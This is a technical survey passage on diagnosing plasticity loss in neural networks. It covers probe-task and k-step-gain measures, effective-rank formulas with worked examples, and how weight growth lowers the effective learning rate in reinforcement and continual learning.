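Lyle and colleagues give a good reason not to test a network on the agent's real targets. In a game where rewards are very rare, a network that can output only zero already has a low error on those targets, so it would pass the test despite being unable to learn anything.

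*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* describes a shorter version that later work often adopts. Its measure is

$$P(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\left[\ell(\theta_t^{*})\right]$$

where $\theta_t^*$ are the weights after training the copy on a random probe loss $\ell$, and $b$ is a baseline such as the variance of the targets. The loss of plasticity is $P(\theta_t) - P(\theta_0)$, in which $b$ cancels. The researchers paused their DQN agents every 5,000 steps and trained copies on ten random functions for 2,000 steps each, using the agent's own optimiser. That adds 20,000 probe steps for every 5,000 steps of ordinary training, though a probe needs no new play. The learning curves showed that copies from later in training were not getting stuck at a higher error. They were descending more slowly.

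The targets in that study were a rapidly varying random function, with values between −1 and 1, added to the network's average prediction. This creates a problem that can be worked out from the formula. The copy's squared error before any probe training is roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(f_\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where the first term is the variance of the network's own predictions across states and the second is the average square of the random function. As an agent learns to tell good states from bad, its predictions spread out, and the copy starts the probe with a larger error. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, fix this by adding a random offset to the network's prediction for each state:

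$$y = f_\theta(x) + \sin(\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim \text{Unif}[0, 2\pi]$$

The starting error is now about one half per output for every checkpoint, so the results are easier to compare. But the probe is also easier, because the copy only has to adjust its predictions, without unlearning them. According to *Understanding plasticity in neural networks*, plasticity loss appears most reliably when a network must overwrite old predictions, so the older probe may detect damage that the newer one misses.

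The training budget matters for probes as it does for success rates. With a very long budget, the probe measures whether the network can eventually fit the targets, and with a short one it measures how quickly the network fits them.

### The k-step gain

Wang and colleagues turned the probe into a standard score for supervised tasks. Let $L(\theta)$ be the loss of a saved network on a new task, and let $\theta_k$ be its weights after $k$ gradient steps on random batches from that task. The k-step gain is

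$$G^{(k)}(\theta) = \frac{L(\theta) - \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_k)]}{L(\theta)}$$

The expectation is an average over repeated runs with different batches. Bordne and Biedenkapp use essentially the same formula for their probe.

Suppose a fresh network starts with a loss of 2.0, and three runs of 100 steps bring it down to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The mean final loss is 0.8, so the gain is $(2.0 - 0.8)/2.0 = 0.60$. A network with useful earlier training starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.2 on average, which is also a gain of 0.60. Its loss fell by only 0.3, compared with 1.2 for the fresh network, so if we didn't divide by the starting loss, it would look less trainable just because it started with a lower loss. A much later checkpoint that goes from 0.5 to 0.4 has a gain of 0.20, and an evaluator wants to detect this drop from 0.60.

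Dividing by the initial loss also creates problems. If noise in the data keeps any network from getting below a loss of 0.4, a network that starts at 0.5 cannot gain more than 0.20, however trainable it is. Wang and colleagues also set the gain to zero when the initial loss is zero, so a network that already solves the task gets the same score as one that cannot learn at all. It is best to report the initial loss next to the gain.

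Wang and colleagues trained small networks on long sequences of two kinds of task. In one, the network predicts a number from a string of bits, and one of the slowly changing bits flips every 1,000 examples. In the other, it recognises handwritten digits whose pixels are shuffled differently for each task. They saved the network every five tasks and measured its gain after 1, 10 and 100 steps on separate test tasks. They then checked how often internal measures ranked pairs of checkpoints in the same order as the gains did, which ranged from about a third of the time to almost always.

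Gains rose quickly over the early tasks and then slowly declined. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early tasks probably taught the network something useful for similar ones, until the damage outweighed this benefit. A comparison with the initial network can therefore miss much of a decline. A network whose gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and falls back to 0.5 has lost more than a third of its peak trainability but still matches its starting point. Measuring gain at regular intervals avoids this mistake. The experiments covered only supervised learning, with networks of a few hundred units at most.

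### A fixed probe for language models

The largest test of this kind comes from June 2026. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, researchers trained eight language models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters outside the embedding table, on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn. Each language got 5 billion tokens (word pieces) of fresh text, and the cycle then started again. The probe task was always Vietnamese, which the models never saw in ordinary training. After each cycle, a copy of the model trained on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese while the researchers tracked its loss on held-out text. A smaller area under this loss curve means faster learning. They reported the change since the first cycle:

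$$100 \times \left(\frac{AUC_k}{AUC_1} - 1\right)$$

Because the probe is always the same, the eight training languages do not need to be equally hard. Vietnamese has little in common with them, which limits how much earlier training can help. The researchers restarted the optimiser at the start of every task, so stale optimiser state cannot explain a decline.

Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined straight after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model did so only after the seventh. Before that, the larger models improved, and the largest reduced its area by more than 1.5%. To estimate when the decline sets in, the researchers probed more often and fitted a curve to the low points:

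$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

Here $T$ is the number of language blocks before the decline and $P$ is the number of parameters. Doubling the model's size multiplies $T$ by about 1.8, so the delay grows less than proportionally with size. For a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly agrees with an earlier report that models of this size were harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. However, the prediction extrapolates to three times the size of the largest model tested, and two of the eight models lie well off the curve.

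The study's probe results also depended on which language the model had just trained on. Models learned Vietnamese better after a block of English and worse after Japanese, and these differences were often larger than the decline itself. For the more frequent probes, the researchers therefore tested only after Chinese, German and Russian, which helped about equally, and smoothed the results. The baseline is each model after its own first cycle, so a positive reading does not mean that a fresh model would have learned Vietnamese faster.

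Three of the models also trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and they too eventually declined. The problem can therefore appear without abrupt task changes.

### When the agent gathers its own data

The researchers chose the data in all the language-model and digit experiments. In reinforcement learning, the agent's policy determines what data it sees. If the agent stops improving, its network may no longer be able to learn, or the agent may never encounter the experience it needs to learn from. This is why *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* relied mainly on supervised tasks.

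Nikishin and colleagues designed a test to separate the two explanations. They freeze the last layers of a saved agent's value network, $h_\theta$, and add two identical copies of newly initialised layers, one trainable and one frozen:

$$h_\theta(x) + h_{\theta'_1}(x) - h_{\theta'_2}(x)$$

The two copies cancel at first, so the switch itself does not change the agent's predictions or behaviour. The agent can then learn through the fresh layers $\theta'_1$, with the same number of trainable weights as before. If it improves faster than an unaltered copy of the agent, lost trainability was probably holding it back.

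In the Atari games Phoenix and Assault, the agent had stopped improving and its learning curves looked alike. The new layers doubled its final score in Phoenix but made no difference in Assault. At a score of around 2,800, Assault enters a phase that requires an action the agent had never needed before, so the obstacle was exploration. Nikishin and colleagues used only three runs per game, and they describe lost plasticity only as their best interpretation of the gains, since new layers could help for other reasons.

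Researchers treat Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, as a test of exploration. Lyle and colleagues substantially improved agents' performance on it without a better exploration method, by adding a loss term that held some additional network outputs near their initial values. What looked like poor exploration was partly the network's reduced ability to learn from the few rewards the agent found.

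Exploration and trainability can also affect each other directly. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied PPO agents that choose continuous actions, such as motor settings, by drawing them at random around a preferred action $\mu(s)$. The spread of the draws, $\sigma$, sets how much the agent explores and tends to shrink during training. For one action $a$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\mu$ is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Since $a - \mu$ is typically about as large as $\sigma$, this gradient is about $1/\sigma$ in size. Grieco and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the gradients of the full PPO objective also grow as $1/\sigma$, and that its sharpest curvature grows as $1/\sigma^2$. Other researchers have linked larger gradients and sharper curvature to lost plasticity, and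 here both result from reduced exploration. In the experiments, established remedies for lost plasticity appeared to work partly by changing $\sigma$.

Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC agents to control simulated bodies with noisy sensors and motors, and probed them throughout training. Probe scores fell most early on, but in the hardest noisy settings the agents failed mainly because their value estimates diverged, not because trainability had gradually declined.

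A supervised probe trains a copy of the network on stored states, so the copy does not have to explore. The probe measures the ability to fit targets, which an agent needs to raise its return but which does not guarantee a higher return. If the states come from the agent's own replay buffer, two checkpoints are also tested on different inputs. A fixed probe batch, like the 512 states that Nisioti and colleagues used, avoids this, but it may include situations that the agent no longer encounters later in training.

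## Effective rank of a layer's activations

Effective rank measures how many directions contribute substantially to a layer's activations. Computing it takes one forward pass on a batch of inputs and one matrix calculation. Researchers have proposed a falling effective rank as a sign of declining trainability.

### From activations to a number

The evaluator first chooses a layer. Most reinforcement learning papers use the last hidden layer of the value network. The evaluator then runs a probe batch through the network, records the layer's activations in the representation matrix $\Phi$ (one row per input, one column per unit), computes the singular values of $\Phi$, and condenses them into a single number.

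With four inputs and four units, the matrix might be:

$$\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 3.25 & 2.25 & 2.25 & 2.25 \\ 2.25 & 3.25 & 2.25 & 2.25 \\ 2.25 & 2.25 & 3.25 & 2.25 \\ 2.25 & 2.25 & 2.25 & 3.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each unit outputs 3.25 on one of the four inputs, a different one for each unit, and 2.25 on the other three. The singular values of the activation matrix are 10, 1, 1 and 1. The 10 corresponds to the pattern that all four inputs share, and the 1s correspond to the differences between inputs. The matrix has rank 4, but one direction is ten times as strong as any other.

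### Four formulas

The entropy rank turns the singular values into shares that add up to 1. It then takes the exponential of their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread:

$$\text{entropy rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If $k$ directions are equally strong and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $k$. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* uses this formula.

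The threshold rank is the smallest number of directions whose singular values add up to 99% of the total:

$$\text{threshold rank} = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{j}\sigma_j} \ge 0.99\Big\}$$

*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) used effective rank and drew attention to rank in reinforcement learning.

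The 99% energy rank, which Wang and colleagues use beside the entropy rank, is the same count with squared singular values:

$$\text{energy rank} = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{j}\sigma_j^2} \ge 0.99\Big\}$$

The stable rank divides the sum of the squares by the largest square:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers That Never Stop Learning*, list it next to the entropy rank among their measures.

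For the matrix above, the shares are 10/13, 1/13, 1/13 and 1/13, which gives an entropy rank of about 2.2. The first three singular values add up to only 92% of the total, so the threshold rank is 4. The squared singular values are 100, 1, 1 and 1, and the first three make up 99.03% of their sum, so the energy rank is 3. The stable rank is 103/100 = 1.03.

| Singular values | Entropy rank | Threshold rank | 99% energy rank | Stable rank |
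|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 4 | 3 | 1.03 |
| 6, 6, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The formulas agree when all the nonzero singular values are equal. For singular values of 10, 1, 1, 1, they give ranks from about 1 to 4, so a rank of 4 in one paper and a rank of 1 in another could describe the same layer. The measures can also move in opposite directions. If a layer's singular values went from 10, 1, 1, 1 to 6, 6, 0, 0 during training, its threshold rank would halve while its stable rank nearly doubled.

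The stable rank is low for singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 because it depends heavily on the strongest direction, which here is the average response. ReLU units never output negative numbers, so the average response of a ReLU layer is usually large. Subtracting each unit's average over the batch changes the singular values to 1, 1, 1 and 0, and all four formulas then give 3. A paper should therefore state whether its authors centred the activations. Multiplying the matrix by a constant changes none of the four results.

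Papers use the same names for different formulas. In *Plasticine*, a software package for measuring plasticity in reinforcement learning, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the threshold rank "stable rank" and the entropy rank "effective rank". Sun and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, use "stable rank" for the ratio of squares and abbreviate it to "srank", which is Kumar and colleagues' abbreviation for the threshold rank.

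### Why a low rank might slow learning

Two inputs with identical rows in $\Phi$ get the same output for any output weights $w$. Kumar and colleagues call this aliasing. Aliasing is harmless if the two inputs should have the same value, and it can help the network generalise. It becomes a problem when a new task requires different values for them.

Rows that are nearly identical cause a milder problem. Suppose gradient descent trains only the output weights, on the loss $\tfrac12\lVert \Phi w - y\rVert^2$ for targets $y$. The error $e = \Phi w - y$ then changes at each step as follows:

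$$e \leftarrow (I - \eta\,\Phi\Phi^\top)\,e$$

Each step multiplies the error along the $i$-th direction by $1 - \eta\sigma_i^2$. With the worked matrix and a learning rate of 0.01, one step removes all of the error along the strong direction but only 1% of the error along each weak direction. The learning rate cannot be much higher, because above 0.02 the error along the strong direction grows.

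The network therefore learns in one step to raise or lower all four outputs together, but it learns slowly which of the four should be higher. Ten steps would remove only about 18% of the loss on a task that consists entirely of telling the inputs apart, which is a low k-step gain. If all four targets were equal, the same network would reach a perfect gain after one step.

In a real network the earlier layers also learn, and they can separate inputs that the last hidden layer has merged. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's updates, also change the calculation. A high rank does not guarantee trainability either, since Wang and colleagues have constructed high-rank networks that cannot learn a particular task at all.

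### Networks that learn from their own predictions

Value networks have a particular reason to lose rank. An agent such as DQN does not wait for the end of an episode to find out the return. It trains its network towards a target that combines the reward it has just received with the value that an older copy of the network predicts for the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s', a')$$

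This is called bootstrapping. Kumar and colleagues analysed it with a simplified model in which training on each new set of targets is a regression that favours smooth functions. Each round of training gives

$$Q_{k+1} = A\,(R + \gamma P Q_k)$$

Here $R$ holds the rewards, $P$ describes which situations follow which, and $A$ is a matrix that shrinks weak patterns more than strong ones. Starting from $Q_0 = 0$ and writing $S = \gamma P A$, the values after $k$ rounds are

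$$Q_k = A\,(I + S + S^2 + \dots + S^{k-1})\,R$$

Suppose $S$ multiplies one pattern by 0.9 and another by 0.1. After one round, the sum in brackets multiplies both patterns by 1. The factors are 1.9 and 1.1 after two rounds, and 6.5 and 1.1 after ten, so the second pattern is then scaled by about a sixth as much as the first. Kumar and colleagues prove that this imbalance tends to grow with further rounds, although the rank can occasionally rise from one round to the next.

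They also analysed networks without activation functions, in which gradient descent makes the large singular values of the features grow faster than the small ones. The targets can raise the rank again, but this effect disappears once they are close to the network's previous predictions, so the rank keeps falling. Both analyses simplify heavily, but they predict that the rank of a value network will fall as it trains.

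Kumar and colleagues trained DQN offline, on a fixed dataset of recorded play, and calculated the threshold rank on a minibatch of the training data. On Atari games, the rank fell to between 20 and 100, out of a possible 512, by the end of training. A dataset four times as large did not prevent the collapse. When agents gathered their own data, taking more gradient steps per step of play made the rank fall earlier and lowered returns.

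In further experiments on Atari and small grid worlds, Kumar and colleagues tested the role of bootstrapping. The rank did not collapse when the network learned from complete observed returns instead of its own predictions. It did collapse when they gave the network fresh weights at the start of every round. Fresh weights have no earlier damage, so the low rank in this case came from the targets. A low rank alone therefore does not prove that a network's weights have deteriorated over a long sequence.

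One of their tests comes close to measuring trainability. In the grid world, where they could calculate the correct values, they checked how well a linear function of the features could fit those values at different points in training. The error rose as the rank collapsed. But this test holds the earlier layers fixed, so it measures what the existing features can express, not what the whole network could still learn.

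Kumar and colleagues then tried to keep the rank up by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_p = \sigma_{\max}^2 - \sigma_{\min}^2$$

| Agent | Setting | Median change in score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Offline Atari | +74.5% |
| CQL, an algorithm designed for offline data | Offline Atari | +14.1% |
| Rainbow | Atari, agent gathers its own data | +20.6% |
| DQN | Atari, agent gathers its own data | −11.5% |

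The penalty improved offline DQN on all 16 games, but it also limits the overall size of the activations, so some of the benefit may have nothing to do with rank. Kumar and colleagues say that the penalty treats a symptom and not the root cause.

### Long sequences of tasks

Bootstrapping cannot be the only cause of falling rank, because rank also falls in supervised learning. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units learned 800 digit-recognition tasks, each with its pixels shuffled differently. Before each task, the researchers ran 2,000 images through the network and calculated the average entropy rank of its layers. The rank declined over the sequence. Accuracy on new tasks improved at first, then declined too.

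The researchers suggest that each task leaves the network with a low-rank solution, from which training on the next task begins. Such a solution can work well for the task that produced it, but it is a worse starting point because many units provide little information that the next task could use. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, a later paper from the same group, adds that many units became inactive or similar to one another. Both changes lower the rank, since an inactive unit adds a column of zeros to the representation matrix and a duplicate unit repeats an existing column.

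The digit experiments also contain evidence against a simple link between rank and accuracy. The researchers compared several common training techniques, averaging over 30 runs. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, stopped the decline in rank after about 200 tasks, but final accuracy was no better than with ordinary training. A penalty on large weights improved final accuracy, although the rank kept falling. Only shrink-and-perturb, which regularly shrinks the weights and adds a little noise, both stopped the decline in rank and kept accuracy almost level.

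### Does rank track performance?

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, ran a much larger set of experiments on offline agents. They computed the threshold rank on 512 inputs for agents trained on Atari games, a suite of small diagnostic tasks and a first-person 3D environment. With one algorithm, small minibatches and a few learning rates, Atari agents with a higher rank at the end of training earned higher returns. When they included more algorithms, network designs and settings, the correlation disappeared. Some agents with collapsed ranks performed as well as the best agents in the first comparison, and some with high ranks performed badly.

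Both the rank and its correlation with return depend largely on the activation function. Gulcehre and colleagues trained DQN with 256 combinations of settings on two Atari games. Rank and return were strongly correlated in networks with ReLU units, but not in networks with tanh units, whose outputs vary smoothly between −1 and 1. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67, more than any other change they tried, without a matching improvement in returns. In the 3D environment, the rank did not collapse in agents with a tanh-based memory layer, but it fell to very small values when the researchers replaced tanh with ReLU.

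Rank also meant different things at different times. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in the training of offline DQN agents with ReLU units:

| Phase | Rank | Returns | Inactive units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple behaviour | Drops within a few updates, sometimes below 10, then starts to recover | Low, but not harmed by the drop | Few |
| Complex behaviour | Rises, then levels off | High | Not reported as a cause |
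| Underfitting, in some runs only | Collapses again, often to 1 | Often collapse | Many |

A low effective rank can therefore come from an agent that has barely started to learn or from one whose network is failing. After long training, rank was highest at intermediate learning rates. At low rates the agents were still in the first phase, and at high rates many of their units had stopped responding to any input. An evaluator can often tell these cases apart with the whole curve and a count of inactive units, but not with a single reading.

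Three further results show rank and return moving separately:

- Agents trained to imitate the recorded play had a much higher rank than DQN agents and earned lower returns.
- Adding a strong auxiliary loss, which trains the network to recognise altered versions of the same image, prevented the collapse in rank but made the agents worse.
- Some agents continued training on data from a frozen copy of themselves. With ordinary Q-learning, their rank stayed level while their performance collapsed. When they learned from complete returns, the rank rose and performance still fell.

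Gulcehre and colleagues also tested whether they could use rank to choose the best learning rate without playing the game. They scored each choice by its regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best available option. After 2 million training steps, choosing the network with the highest rank gave an average regret of 0.24, compared with 0.45 for choosing the one with the fewest inactive units. After 20 million steps, choosing by rank did worse, with an average regret of 0.40 compared with 0.25 for inactive units.

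These results are strong evidence against using rank as a proxy for returns. They are weaker evidence about trainability, because Gulcehre and colleagues did not test whether their networks could learn a new task. An agent with a low rank and a high return might still learn its next task slowly.

### Reinforcement learning findings from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies report falling ranks in some agents but not others. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes UniZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of its games and trains on eight Atari games at once. On the harder games, its performance collapsed and the entropy rank of a hidden layer fell at the same time.

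*R2R2* (2026) studied agents that reuse their data heavily, making 20 gradient updates per environment step. On a simulated humanoid running task, the rank declined steadily in the agent trained without a penalty on redundant features. Adding the penalty kept the rank high and substantially improved performance, but it did not keep the rank high when the researchers also centred the features during training. Because the penalty changed rank and performance together, the experiment cannot show that one caused the other.

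The rank can rise in a standard DQN agent. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked the threshold rank of DQN on a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout. In a layer of 128 units, the rank rose from around 107 to about 119 over 40 million steps. The paper's proposed method reached a similar rank much earlier and learned faster, but the researchers say that their experiments cannot establish causality. The DQN agent gathered its own data, whereas Kumar and colleagues had found rank collapse to be worst with offline data or with many updates per step of play.

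The most detailed recent evidence comes from Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*. They trained SAC agents with unusually wide value networks (2,048 units per layer) and up to 16 gradient updates per environment step, because this combination often makes training unstable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the median entropy rank fell from 414.8 before learning began to 120.3 at the first measurement afterwards. Yet at 16 updates per step, returns kept rising for the rest of the 60,000-step run, and no value network diverged.

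The collapse may still have been harmful. Bu and colleagues also reset the value networks at regular intervals, and the agents with resets finished ahead in all six paired runs. The networks with collapsed ranks could learn, but probably not as well as fresh ones. Returns were low in all of these experiments, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

The choice of baseline matters when rank is used to trigger resets. They set a rule that would reset a network if its rank dropped below 60% of the highest value measured since learning began. The rule never triggered a reset, because the big drop happened as learning started and the rank then stayed at 73% or more of its later peak. Compared with the untrained network, the rank had fallen by 71%.

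On two other simulated bodies, Walker2d and Ant, some value networks diverged, meaning that their errors grew out of control. A fall in rank during the first 10,000 steps helped predict which networks would diverge within 80,000 steps. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this prediction scored 0.79 on Walker2d and 0.94 on Ant. Early growth in the networks' value estimates scored 0.78 and 0.98. In a separate set of 24 runs that diverged, the rank moved away from its usual level in only 14, typically about 500 steps after the value estimates did. In these agents, the rank therefore gave little warning beyond that of the value estimates, which the trainer already computes.

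### Batch, layer and width

The rank of the representation matrix cannot exceed its number of rows or columns, so a batch of 256 inputs caps the rank of a 512-unit layer at 256. A batch just large enough to avoid the cap still gives a low reading. If a layer's units were all independent and normally distributed, a batch with as many inputs as the layer has units would give an entropy rank of about 80% of the layer's width, and a batch many times larger would give close to 100%. Bu and colleagues used 2,048 inputs for 2,048 units, and Gulcehre and colleagues used 512 inputs for layers of 64 to 512 units. Their readings are suitable for tracking one network over time, but not for comparing with readings at a different batch size.

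The effective rank also depends on the inputs used to compute it. Kumar and colleagues took theirs from the agent's replay buffer rather than a fixed probe batch. If an agent's behavior becomes repetitive, its buffer fills with similar states, which alone can lower the rank.

Rank usually varies from layer to layer. Gulcehre and colleagues trained networks of different depths on small tasks and found that rank fell from the lower layers to the higher ones. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image classifier with 12 transformer blocks that learned 200 tasks in sequence. Rank held fairly steady in the early blocks and shrank quickly in the later ones. Within a block, the feed-forward part had a lower rank than the attention part. An average over all layers, like the one in the digit experiments, could hide a collapse confined to the last few.

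Wider layers can reach higher ranks, so a rank of 100 means something different in a layer of 128 units than in one of 2,048. Dividing the rank by the width helps, but there is still no fixed fraction below which a layer becomes hard to train. Gulcehre and colleagues varied the width of one layer in small networks trained on a game of catching falling objects. Very narrow layers hurt performance, but some agents solved the game with a small rank in the last hidden layer. The rank a layer needs depends on the task, and in continual learning the next task is usually unknown.

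If every unit in a layer outputs zero on every input, all the singular values are zero and the formulas are undefined. Wang and colleagues set the rank to 0 in that case. Gulcehre and colleagues' published code returns 1, the same value it gives for a layer whose activations all lie along one direction.

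## Growth of the weights

Effective rank does not measure scale, so many researchers also track the size of the weights, which tends to rise over long training runs. Weight size is the easiest internal measure to compute because it needs only a saved copy of the network and no probe batch.

### Ways of measuring size

The usual weight norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

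$$\lVert W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* uses the mean absolute value of the weights. Nisioti and colleagues use the root mean square, which is the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. The Frobenius norm is larger for bigger networks even if their individual weights are no larger, so the two averages are better for comparing networks of different sizes.

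The distance from initialisation, $\lVert W_t - W_0 \rVert_F$, measures how far the weights have moved since training began. Suppose a layer has two weights that start at 3 and 4, and training moves them to 4 and −3. The Frobenius norm is 5 and the mean absolute weight is 3.5 both before and after, but the weights are now about 7.1 away from where they started. A flat norm curve therefore does not show that a network has stayed near its starting point. *Fast TRAC* (2024) treats excessive drift from a reference point as a key problem in lifelong reinforcement learning, and introduces an optimiser that pulls the weights back towards that point.

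A single norm for the whole network can hide growth in a small layer. If one layer has a million weights and another has a thousand, and the weights in each have a root mean square of 0.03, the layers' norms are 30 and about 0.95. Multiplying the small layer's weights by ten then raises the overall norm by only about 5%.

### Why weights grow

The growth of the weights has no complete explanation. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) describes the cause as unclear and suggests that training may be slowly diverging. For one common type of layer, though, the growth follows from the geometry.

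Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the weighted sums that a layer computes for an input and divides the result by their standard deviation, before the layer applies its activation function. If all the layer's weights and any offsets double, the sums and their standard deviation double too, so the output stays the same. The layer's output $f$ is therefore scale-invariant in its parameters $\theta$, meaning that $f(c\theta) = f(\theta)$ for any $c > 0$.

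Moving the weights $\theta$ along their own direction changes nothing, so the gradient $g$ must be perpendicular to $\theta$. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the norm after one gradient step:

$$\lVert \theta - \eta g \rVert^2 = \lVert \theta \rVert^2 + \eta^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

Each step perpendicular to the weights increases their norm, whatever the task. If each step has a length of 0.01 and the norm starts at 1, it reaches 1.4 after 10,000 steps and 10 after 990,000. In practice, momentum makes the steps not quite perpendicular, and many training setups include a penalty that shrinks the weights. The norm still tends to grow over the many steps of a long task sequence.

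Weights usually grow in layers without normalisation too. A classifier that already labels every example correctly can still reduce its loss by scaling up its outputs. Task switches probably add to the growth, since *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* reports large gradients, and therefore large steps, just after a switch. In the 800-task digit experiments of *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, the mean absolute weight rose over the sequence at every learning rate shown.

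### The effective learning rate

In a scale-invariant layer, large weights slow learning in a way that can be worked out exactly. Differentiating both sides of $f(c\theta) = f(\theta)$ with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\nabla f(c\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla f(\theta)$$

so weights that are ten times larger have gradients ten times smaller. The loss $L$ depends on the layer only through its output, so the same holds for $\nabla L$. Now write the weights as $\theta = r u$, where $r$ is their norm and $u$ has length 1. A step of plain gradient descent gives

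$$\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta) = r u - \frac{\eta}{r}\nabla L(u) = r\left(u - \frac{\eta}{r^2}\nabla L(u)\right)$$

Because the factor $r$ in front has no effect on the output, the layer behaves exactly like one with weights of length 1 and a learning rate of $\eta / r^2$, called the effective learning rate. One factor of $r$ arises because the gradient shrinks as the weights grow, and the other because a step of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one.

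Adam and similar optimisers divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the length of a step hardly depends on the gradient. Approximating the update by $\eta \nabla L / \lVert \nabla L \rVert$ leaves only the second factor, and the effective rate is $\eta / r$. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, give both formulas. With a learning rate of 0.01:

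| Weight norm | Effective rate, plain gradient descent | Effective rate, Adam (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

A tenfold increase in the norm thus cuts the effective learning rate a hundredfold under gradient descent and about tenfold under Adam. According to *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023), a 2021 paper by Dohare and colleagues suggested that large weights are hard to change with Adam because the learning rate limits the size of its updates.

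Lyle and colleagues checked the correspondence with pairs of normalised networks that had the same starting weights and saw the same images in the same order. In one network the norm could grow. In the other, they rescaled each layer to its original norm after every step and lowered its learning rate to match the first network's effective rate. When they corrected the learning rate separately for each layer, the two networks learned identically, as expected from the algebra. When they used a single correction for the whole network, the learning curves were nearly the same. Weight growth in a fully normalised network therefore amounts to an unintended learning-rate schedule.

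### Curvature and saturated units

Without normalisation, large weights in one layer can instead increase the gradients in another. Consider a network with two weights and output $w_2 w_1 x$, trained on the loss $\tfrac12 (w_2 w_1 x - y)^2$. The curvature of the loss with respect to $w_1$ is $(w_2 x)^2$, so gradient descent on $w_1$ is stable only if the learning rate is below $2/(w_2 x)^2$. With $x = 1$, raising $w_2$ from 1 to 10 lowers that limit from 2 to 0.02. A learning rate that worked on the first task could therefore make training unstable on a later one, once the weights have grown.

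Large weights can also saturate units. A tanh unit with a large input has an output close to −1 or 1 and passes back almost no gradient. The same can happen to the softmax function, which turns outputs into probabilities. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* adds that weights often grow at different rates in different layers, so one learning rate can be too high for some layers and too low for others. Klein and colleagues list another proposed link, that large weights make the gradients for different inputs sparse or nearly parallel.

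Lyle and colleagues (2024) showed two of these effects in one experiment. They trained small image classifiers on random labels and reshuffled the labels 500 times. As the weights grew, the gradients of the outputs grew to unstable sizes in the network without normalisation and shrank sharply in the one with layer normalisation. Both networks got worse at learning new labels. When they rescaled the normalised network's weights to their initial norm after each task, it kept learning as well as a fresh network.

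Saturation also makes the weight norm a less reliable diagnostic. In a similar test with 15 million training steps, *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* found that the weights grew in every architecture that lost plasticity. In networks without normalisation they grew quickly at first and then levelled off, because saturated units pass back no gradients to increase them further. A network that can barely learn may therefore end up with smaller weights than one that still can. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* had found in 2023 that the link between weight size and plasticity loss varied with the environment. Larger weights went with greater loss when the agent's observations were colour photographs, but with slightly less when they were handwritten digits.

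### Preventing growth: work up to 2024

To test whether weight growth is harmful, researchers have tried preventing it. The simplest method is L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. In the digit experiments of *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, L2 regularisation and shrink-and-perturb were the only techniques that stopped the mean absolute weight from rising, and the only ones that improved final accuracy. Shrink-and-perturb, which also adds noise, did better than L2 regularisation alone, so small weights don't fully explain the improvement. However, Maheshwari and colleagues note that pulling weights towards zero sometimes worsens the collapse in rank. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* reports that L2 regularisation interfered with learning in Atari agents, although it worked very well with layer normalisation in image classification.

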